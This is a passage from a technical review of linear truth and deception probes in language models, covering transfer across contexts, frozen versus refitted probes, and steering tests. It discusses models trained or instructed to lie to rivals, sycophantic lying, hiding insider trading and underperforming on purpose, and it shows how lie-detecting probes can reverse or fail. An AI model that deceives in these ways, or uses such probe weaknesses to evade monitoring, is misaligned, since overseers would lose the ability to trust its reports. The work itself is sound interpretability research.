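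In the notation for instructions, the truth τ is the product of the prescribed answer τs and the role s. A linear probe can add two features but not multiply them, so it could not recover the truth in both roles from the prescribed answer and the role alone. The final layer must contain something more, which favours the view that later layers add a planned answer without erasing the truth. However, Jayabahu did not keep the jointly trained probes' scores on new ally trials, so the test of whether one probe works in both roles is incomplete.

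### What the game leaves open

The biggest limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers it may be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu examined this with prompts that give the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". Other prompts use "more" instead, so neither the lengths nor the rule alone gives the bit. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the jointly trained probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which makes direct copying unlikely. But in one of the two runs, this model answered only 73% of ally questions correctly and lied to rivals 55% of the time. Three attempts to train a model to deceive only rivals in this version of the task failed.

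The jointly trained probe also had more training examples, 700 against about 350 for the ally-trained one, and Jayabahu did not run the test with equal numbers. The extra examples seem unlikely to explain a change from 0.006 to 1.000, because more ally trials would not determine which label the fitting method favors. Still, the experiment doesn't measure how much the extra examples and the joint training each contributed.

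Being able to read a bit from a model's activations also does not show that the model believes or uses it. In the instructed Gemma model, Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the activations at layer 32. Among rival trials with a bit of 1, the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while the jointly trained direction, which detected truth better, moved it only between 37% and 52%. Almost no trials with a bit of 0 became truthful, so both directions seem to have pushed the model towards the answer "1" rather than towards the truth.

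*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) similarly reports that one direction predicted the label significantly better than chance, with a score of 0.632, but that removing it did not change the model's behaviour.

### Frozen probes against refitted ones

Researchers who compare prompts often train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu tested this practice by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, ranging from a hint to an absolute rule. The model answered with the digit itself. Jayabahu trained a refitted probe on the ally trials of each version. Jayabahu also trained a frozen probe on the ally trials of one reference version and applied it unchanged to the other 14.

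| AUROC on rival trials | Refitted probes | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Range over the 14 versions | 0.080 to 1.000 | 0.875 to 1.000 |
| Version with the largest gap | 0.080 | 0.986 |
| Median difference between versions with similar rates of lying | 0.335 | 0.025 |

In the version with the largest gap, both probes classified every new ally trial correctly. The frozen probe's direction still ranked the rival trials well, so much of the change came from the probe. Without this comparison, the refitted scores would suggest that some instructions reverse the truth direction.

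As an invented example, suppose that truth shifts an activation by ±(1, 0), that the prescribed answer shifts it by ±(0, 1), and that the standard deviation is 0.1 along both axes. Among ally trials, true ones then lie around (1, 1) and false ones around (−1, −1). Among rival trials, true ones lie around (1, −1) and false ones around (−1, 1). Probes along (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) have a cosine of 0.98, and both separate true from false ally trials perfectly. On rival trials, the first has an AUROC of 0.98 and the second 0.02. A slight difference in the training activations could change which probe training finds.

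More training examples from the same prompt would not remove this dependence. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions for whether a model's activations reflect that it is being tested. Noël wrapped identical tasks in six wordings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use, then paired them to get 36 directions per model. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37. Only 27% of the variance among directions was common to all wordings. In the Qwen2.5 family, changing only the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation between model size and probe score from 0.94 to −0.82.

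A frozen probe can miss information that a refitted probe can still read. When Jayabahu trained probes on both roles in the game with a stated bit and applied them unchanged to the queue questions, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the queue questions reached 1.000. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from probes whose accuracy fell from 21–29% to about 12% when the researchers removed the numbering from a text.

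Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one helps explain why a probe's score falls, but doesn't always settle the question. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding task. The score of a probe frozen on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each stage fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The final gap of 0.078 shows that the frozen probe fits the trained model less well than the refitted one. It doesn't show how much of the total decline comes from a rotated direction and how much from lost information, because a refitted probe can also do worse when the information becomes harder to read linearly.

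Whether a probe transfers can also depend on the token. In *Represented but misread*, when developers trained a base model further, probes for who had written a text changed little at the text's own tokens but transferred only partly where the model formed its answer. If a frozen probe fails only at the answer, the cause may therefore be a change in how the model prepares its reply.

### What a score below chance implies

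An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe reads something that correlates positively with truth in its training context and negatively in the new one. Its reversed scores may reflect only the planned lie. In a yes-no task, a model that worked out the opposite of the truth and then discarded the truth would give the same reversed scores as a model that kept both. In Jayabahu's game, the probe trained on both roles makes it more likely that the model kept both.

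A score below chance doesn't show that training taught the model to hide what it knows. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.000 after reward training but at least 0.985 when the model was only instructed to deceive. That gap isn't clear evidence of concealment, because the instructed model also lied to rivals less often. When Jayabahu compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models that always lied to rivals and never to allies, the AUROC was 0.000 for both models in each pair.

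Scores between 0 and 0.5 are harder to interpret. Jayabahu cites a study in which deception probes averaged 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning, with a standard deviation of 0.261. That average could include some probes that reversed and others that still worked. A score of 0.5 could mean that the information is gone, or that truth and the prescribed answer contribute equally to the probe and cancel on rival trials.

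Knowing when to reverse the probe's sign requires knowing whether the model is under pressure to lie, which is often what a monitor is supposed to detect.

### Contexts in which the candidate labels disagree

Training data can separate truth from another candidate label only if it includes at least one context where the two disagree. With both negation and instructions to lie, there are four candidate labels. The table compares each with truth.

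| Context | Truth (τ) | Claim without "not" (τp) | Prescribed answer (τs) | Prescribed answer to the claim without "not" (τps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, honest | same | same | same | same |
| Negated, honest | same | opposite | same | opposite |
| Affirmative, lying | same | same | opposite | opposite |
| Negated, lying | same | opposite | opposite | same |

The first three contexts are the minimum for training, because every other label disagrees with truth in at least one of them. Training on only the first and last would vary both polarity and instruction, but truth would still match the last column in both contexts. A difference of means works better with equal numbers of examples from all four contexts, because the contributions of the other labels then cancel. With only the first three, a third of the polarity-sensitive component remains.

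The disagreements also need to be numerous enough. Jayabahu sets a minimum of 25 examples in which two labels differ. If the labels agree on 95% of trials, this takes 500 trials, and if they agree on 99%, it takes 2,500. This matters for lie detectors that learn to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones. With equal numbers of both, the label "told to lie" agrees with "lied" at the rate

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

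where each d is how often the model lies under that instruction. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions perfectly, and no number of trials could separate the labels.

For a model's own answers, correctness and the model's judgement differ only when the model misjudges an answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models questions about mathematics and films, then asked whether they believed their answers were correct. Lu kept only confident judgements and tested probes on correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Probes trained only on correctness labels from one subject and tested on the other ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones in all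 eight comparisons. The AUROC for this reversed order ranged from 0.567 to 0.874. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before asking the model about its belief.

Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement from all four combinations. The self-judgement direction transferred in every comparison, but the correctness direction scored between 0.167 and 0.441, below chance. Separating the labels was therefore not enough to produce a working correctness probe. One possible reason is that the two directions overlap. If o is the correctness vector and j is the self-judgement vector, the average rejected correct answer minus the average endorsed wrong answer is 2(o − j). Along o, this difference is 2(|o|² − o·j). When o·j is larger than |o|², the difference is negative, so the correctness direction scores rejected correct answers below endorsed wrong ones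 on average, even if the estimate of o is exact.

A probe can also pass every planned test and fail on a label nobody considered. Von Klinski and colleagues found that the Gemma 4 probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on three tests that separated truth from specific alternatives, but had an AUROC of 0.171 when both answers followed a persona's prompt.

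## Separating the context-general component and testing it

The equation v_c = t_G + u_c can describe any set of truth vectors, so researchers can always compute a context-general component t_G, but it may not correspond to anything in the model. The model might use one representation of truth in many contexts and add context-specific signals to it. Or it might have a separate representation for each context, in which case t_G would be a sum that only the probe uses.

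### Four methods and what they assume

The simplest method is to average the truth vectors across contexts, as in the definition of t_G, using equal numbers of true and false statements in each context. Every context counts equally, so the result depends on which contexts are included. Suppose the truth vector is (1, 1) under honest instructions and (1, −1) under an instruction to lie. Averaging one of each gives (1, 0), which removes the component that reverses. Averaging three wordings of the honest instruction with one instruction to lie gives (1, 0.5), which keeps half of that component.

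Least squares fits a separate vector for each property of the context that changes the truth vector. For polarity p and instruction s, the equation is

a ≈ μ_c + τ t_G + τp t_P + τs u

With equal numbers of statements from all four combinations of polarity and instruction, t_G is again the average of the four truth vectors. The equation is more useful when one combination is missing. If there are no negated statements under an instruction to lie, the average of the other three truth vectors is t_G + (t_P + u)/3. Least squares still gives t_G exactly, as half the sum of the negated honest vector, t_G − t_P + u, and the affirmative lying vector, t_G + t_P − u.

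This works only if polarity and instruction don't interact. If the truth vector also contains a term ps·w, least squares on three contexts returns t_G − w instead of t_G, and the error can't be detected from those data. If the equation contains only the term τ t_G, each context is weighted by its number of statements. Bürger and colleagues used this version, with polarity set to zero, to compare directions fitted on increasing numbers of statement types.

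A third method trains one probe, usually logistic regression, on activations pooled from all the contexts. Training fits any direction and threshold that reproduce the labels, and tends to give directions with little noise, but it doesn't estimate a truth vector. As Jayabahu's game shows, the pool must include contexts where truth and its rival labels disagree.

The last method removes what the contexts share and examines the rest. It builds on the removal test for counting dimensions:

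1. Run the removal test on all contexts together for a chosen number of rounds, and record the directions.
2. On what remains, train a separate probe for each context.
3. Test each of these probes on its own context and on the others.

Researchers call the directions from the first step general and those from later steps specific. This assumes that a pooled probe finds only what the contexts share.

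### Why a direction that works everywhere is weak evidence

A direction w scores true statements above false ones on average in context c if w · v_c is positive, where v_c is the truth vector for that context. It does so in every context if all the truth vectors lie in the open half-space that w points into, which is everything strictly on that side of the flat boundary through the origin perpendicular to w.

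Truth vectors from different contexts usually lie in a common half-space, meaning that some direction has a positive dot product with all of them, whether or not they share anything else. The only exception is when some weighted sum of them is zero, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. For two vectors, this happens only if they point in exactly opposite directions. It never happens for linearly independent vectors, which include vectors at right angles to each other. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, even 8,192 truth vectors in random directions would have a 50% chance of lying in a common half-space. A direction that works in ten contexts is therefore almost guaranteed to exist.

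As an example, take four contexts whose truth vectors have the same length m and are all perpendicular:

(m, 0, 0, 0), (0, m, 0, 0), (0, 0, m, 0), (0, 0, 0, m)

Suppose the truth vectors in four contexts are orthogonal, with coordinates (m, 0, 0, 0), (0, m, 0, 0) and so on. Their average is (m/4, m/4, m/4, m/4), which has length m/2 and a cosine of ½ with each of them. In each context, true and false statements lie 2m apart along that context's truth vector and m apart along the average. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, the AUROC is Φ(√2·m/σ) along the context's own vector and Φ(m/(√2·σ)) along the average. When m is about 2σ, these are 0.998 and about 0.92. So a "general" direction with an AUROC of 0.92 in all four contexts can arise from four unrelated vectors. If m were twice as large, the average would reach 0.998, and the loss of separation would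 be easy to miss.

Swapping "true" and "false" in the last two contexts changes the average to (m/4, m/4, −m/4, −m/4), which separates the swapped labels just as well. In this example, a pooled probe can therefore learn truth in some contexts and falsehood in others as easily as it can learn truth in all of them.

The result is different if truth vectors overlap. If k vectors have equal lengths and every pair has a cosine of ρ, their average has a cosine of √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k) with each of them. Its cosine with a new vector that also has a cosine of ρ with each of them is ρ divided by that number. The table gives the resulting AUROC, assuming that each vector has an AUROC of 0.998 in its own context.

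| Contexts in the average | Nothing shared (ρ = 0), contexts included | Nothing shared, new context | Partly shared (ρ = 0.25), contexts included | Partly shared, new context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

With only four training contexts, performance on those contexts differs little between ρ = 0.25 and ρ = 0. Testing on a context left out of training separates the two cases clearly. Swapping the labels in two of the four contexts also helps tell them apart, because it lowers the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.89 when ρ = 0.25 but leaves it at 0.92 when ρ = 0.

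### Probes trained on many tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on new contexts in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. The hyperplane is the boundary between the answers a probe classifies as correct and those it classifies as incorrect. The team grouped 49 datasets into 17 tasks and trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks, using the outputs of selected attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat. The other eight datasets covered short questions, summaries and sentence completion.

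| Training data or method | Average accuracy on the eight test datasets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on TruthfulQA, a single set of questions | 54% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 65% |
| Logistic regression on 41 datasets | 69% |
| Difference of means on 41 datasets | 70% |
| Logistic regression that also used training examples from the test datasets | 79% |

Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, while adding tasks generally raised accuracy, as expected if each new task cancels more of the context-specific components. In Mistral-7B, the difference of means reached 77% accuracy.

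Truth vectors with nothing in common would give 50% on new tasks, so these results favour a shared component. However, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many datasets that originally contained only correct ones, so some of the transfer could come from a style shared by machine-written answers.

### Orthogonal directions for correct answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether Qwen 2.5 7B had correctly answered questions from seven datasets. Probes trained on each of three sets of general factual questions transferred to the other two, but probes for biology questions and for two sets of mathematics problems did not transfer. AUROC also dropped substantially when a probe was trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh. A more flexible classifier,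 which chose between 16 small networks depending on the activation, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as nearly orthogonal. But a cosine well below 0.5 can still indicate clear similarity, as the table above shows for a cosine of 0.25. When the team trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, most pairs shared less than 15% of the dimensions they used.

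They also used labels from the target task to choose the best weighted sum of the other six probes, and this sum still performed worse than a probe trained on the target task. This shows that each task has a task-specific part, but it doesn't rule out a shared part.

The other argument from Azizian and colleagues is weaker. Training one probe on all seven datasets gave about the same results as adding up seven separately trained probes. They reason that overlapping directions would have interfered in the sum, so the directions must be approximately orthogonal. But directions that point partly the same way reinforce each other, and only opposing directions interfere. The result is compatible with either a shared component or seven unrelated directions.

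These cosines are between logistic regression weights, so they can differ from the cosines between truth vectors. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, avoid this problem by using the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers. They computed it separately for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. No pair of directions had a cosine above about 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B none exceeded 0.10.

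Noise makes these cosines smaller. Each direction is an average difference over 50 questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this average was 11.2 times as long as the typical standard deviation of the individual differences along one dimension. With 4,096 dimensions and 50 questions, noise alone would produce a length of about √(4,096/50), or 9, in the same units, so only about a third of the squared length is signal. If the directions for the other tasks are equally noisy, a true cosine of 0.29 would appear as 0.10.

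Transfer between tasks is a more direct test. In three models, the science direction improved accuracy on biology questions by 5 to 20 percentage points over the model's own answer probabilities. On a sentence-completion task, it lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points. On TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself raised it by 38 to 45. Correctness thus seems to have components that similar tasks share, but these help little on dissimilar tasks.

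### Rewording and harder statements

Each rewording of a sentence is also a new context. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes separate true from false statements less well after superficial changes to the input. The result holds across probing methods, model families and datasets, and the paper concludes that how models distinguish true from false statements depends partly on how closely a statement resembles their training data. Averaging the truth vector over many wordings could compensate if rewording only rotates it, but if rewording shortens the vector, no choice of direction can restore the lost separation.

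The counting and arithmetic tasks of Poulis and colleagues seem to do both. They wrote claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list of cities. With two cities, a model can check each one without counting, and probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an AUROC of almost 1. With five cities, a probe trained on five-city claims reached 0.82, while the two-city probe scored 0.57. If the scores are normally distributed, the two-city direction gives only about a fifth of the separation that the five-city direction gives. Most of the drop in probe performance had already occurred at three cities.

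Probes on sums showed a similar pattern at layer 25. A probe trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two and worse still on sums with three. Training on two operations didn't help, since that probe scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues also found this loss of transfer to harder tasks in the three other models they tested.

The truth vectors for the harder tasks are also small relative to everything else in the activations. The probe's direction accounted for 17% of the variance for simple city statements, 1.1% for the five-city counts and 0.5% for sums with three operations. Poulis and colleagues point out that harder statements are also longer. They did not check whether the model could judge these statements correctly. A model that miscounts the cities has no correct verdict to represent, so a weak probe here is poor evidence against a general truth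 direction.

### Five kinds of truth and two of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tries to reconcile the studies that found general directions with those that did not. Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from directions that work in all contexts to directions that work in only one. They built these datasets, mainly for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

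| Dataset | Example or set-up |
|---|---|
| Definitional | a triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | a short description of an action, followed by a verdict on whether it is wrong |
| Sycophantic lying | the model gives up its own answer for the user's |
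| Expectation-inverted lying | a statement after an instruction to speak as a dishonest person |

They also used existing tests of deception in which a model hides insider trading, underperforms on purpose or plays a part.

For the sycophancy set, the model first answered science and mathematics questions on its own. It was then given the same questions by a user who claimed to be an expert and suggested an answer. In the lying examples, the model switched from its first answer to the user's, while in the honest examples the two answers already matched. The final reply agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. The model changed its answer only 8.5% of the time.

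Probes transferred well among the five ordinary kinds of truth, and those trained on definitional truth reached 0.99 on empirical truth. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds. Ying and colleagues take the success of the probe trained on all the kinds together as proof that general directions exist.

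By the half-space argument, the pooled probe's success doesn't establish that lying and the ordinary kinds of truth share a component. The paper describes a true statement after the "dishonest person" instruction as a lie, because it breaks the user's expectation. If the training labels follow that description, the pooled probe learned the opposite of factual truth for this dataset, much like the swapped labels in the four-vector example. The transfer among the five ordinary kinds is stronger evidence of a shared component, since it worked without training on the target kind.

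### A cosine that allows for noise

Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines between probes were close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. They therefore used a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

The weighted cosine gives little weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary. Most of the variance in the 8,192-dimensional activations lay in fewer than 100 dimensions. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five types of noise, it explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%.

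Ying and colleagues leave open why the fit is so close, but part of the reason follows from the formula. Multiplying a probe by Σ and by another probe gives the covariance of their scores, so cos_Σ is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If w_B is a nearly perfect probe for that data, its scores almost reproduce the truth labels, and the correlation measures how well w_A's scores follow those labels, which is much the same thing the AUROC measures.

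In the invented example, two logistic regression probes transferred between prompts even though their ordinary cosine was only 0.12. Their weighted cosine is 0.52. Low cosines between probe weights, like those in Azizian and colleagues' study, are therefore weak evidence of separate truth representations. The failed transfers in that study are stronger evidence. The weighted cosine can't predict transfer to a context without labels, because computing it requires a probe trained on labeled data from that context.

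### Sycophantic lying before and after chat training

The general component may also change with further training. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the ordinary kinds of truth, leaving out the ethical one, and applied them to sycophantic lying in base models and in the chat models trained from them.

| Model | AUROC, base version | AUROC, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
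| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probes for ordinary truth and for sycophancy were also more alike in the base models than in the chat models. In two Qwen models, this difference appeared only when the researchers used a stronger penalty on large weights. They suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The two changes occur together, but the experiment doesn't show that one causes the other. Training might teach a model to agree with users, and the new geometry might only be a result of that.

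### What remains after removing the general directions

To obtain general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues used the removal method described above, which they call Stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection). They first extracted five perpendicular directions from the pooled datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next ones also worked on all datasets. They then removed directions shared by only some datasets, though the paper's counts of these are inconsistent. Finally, they fitted directions to single datasets, and these were accurate on their own dataset and mostly near chance on the others.

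The five general directions reflect the use of logistic regression more than the number of shared components. If the pooled method returned t_G, the average of the truth vectors v_c over all k contexts, then for any direction w perpendicular to t_G, the products w · v_c would add up to k(w · t_G) = 0. They couldn't all be positive, so there could be no second general direction. Logistic regression finds more because it doesn't remove all of t_G.

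The method also finds context-specific directions when the contexts have no direction in common. In the four-vector example, projecting out the average turns the first vector into (0.75m, −0.25m, −0.25m, −0.25m), which keeps 87% of its length. A difference-of-means probe on what remains has an AUROC of 0.99 in its own context and about 0.20 in the other three. Those three values are below chance because the four remainders add up to zero, so they must point partly away from each other.

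A second experiment used LEACE, which makes a label impossible to predict with a linear classifier while changing activations as little as possible. Ying and colleagues erased one of the five kinds of truth from the activations, then trained new probes on the other datasets. These probes still worked perfectly on their own datasets, so no single direction carries all information about truth. There could still be a large shared component, because two truth vectors with a cosine of 0.9 would each keep 44% of their length after the other was removed.

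After the erasure, whether a probe still transferred to other datasets depended on which kind of truth had been erased. If probes for two kinds of truth transfer to each other until a third kind is erased, all three kinds probably have something in common. Ying and colleagues estimate that most of the information is shared by groups of three to six datasets, and that little of it is common to all datasets or specific to one. The estimate relies on the crude approximation that AUROC above chance adds up across shared directions.

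### Steering with general and specific directions

A steering test can show whether the model's answers depend on these directions. Ying and colleagues ran one on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 factual questions with verified answers. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as two people's names, and measured the difference between their log probabilities. They then added a direction at layer 15 and measured how this difference changed.

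| Direction | Average change | Change on the 10% of questions where the model most favoured the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, average over 14 datasets | +0.05 | about +0.10 |
| General | −0.07 | about −0.11 |

The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. In that case, the general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

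The effects are small. A change of +0.05 raises the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%, and −0.07 lowers it by about 7%. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the interventions changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. Comparing the interventions with random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would cause.

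The results also don't fit the labels "general" and "specific" very well. Most of the specific directions helped with ordinary factual questions, although a direction that separates true from false in only one dataset should have little effect on another. Either these directions still share something, or they affect the answers for a reason other than truth. The general direction may have done badly because its training data included sycophantic lying, since the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. A general direction built only from the kinds of truth that transfer to each other might steer better.

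### Which interventions could decide

The evidence supports different conclusions for different groups of contexts. Among plain statements on different subjects, probes transfer to kinds of truth absent from their training data, which a sum of unrelated vectors can't explain. In chat models, probes barely transfer between these statements and sycophantic lying, and only probes trained on both work on both. A sum of separate components explains that result just as well as a shared component hidden by stronger context-specific ones.

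There is less evidence about whether the model uses the shared part. A direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from sentences about cities changed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, but so did a direction derived from text without factual claims. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to judge correctness, the accuracy of their old probes rose from about 70% to 75% without retraining. The fine-tuning apparently strengthened the separation along a direction that already existed, but they did not intervene on that direction.

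The two readings predict different effects from interventions in a context c:

| Intervention in context c | If the model uses a shared component | If it uses a separate, perpendicular vector in each context |
|---|---|---|
| Add the truth vector of another context | answers change | no effect |
| Add a general direction estimated without c | answers change | no effect |
| Add a general direction estimated with c and k − 1 other contexts | answers change | answers change, with 1/√k of the effect of v_c at equal length |
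| Remove the truth vector of another context | use of truth weakens | no effect |

The test in the third row, which resembles the one by Ying and colleagues, distinguishes the readings poorly because both predict some effect in the right direction. The test in the second row is more decisive. Researchers could compute t_G from all contexts except sycophantic lying, split the truth vector for sycophantic lying into a part along t_G and a remainder, and add each part separately at the length it has in the data. If the model uses the shared component, adding the part along t_G should move its answers at least as much as that part's share of the length suggests. If the whole effect comes from the remainder, a probe can read the shared component but the model doesn't use it.

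These tests should use differences of means, with three controls: the same vector with its sign reversed, a random vector of the same length, and prompts where "No" means "true". Because adding a large vector can push activations outside their normal range, a gentler version replaces only an activation's score along the context-general direction t_G with the score of a statement from another context that has the opposite truth value. If this changes the model's true-or-false answer about the original statement but not its other answers, the two contexts share a component that the model uses.
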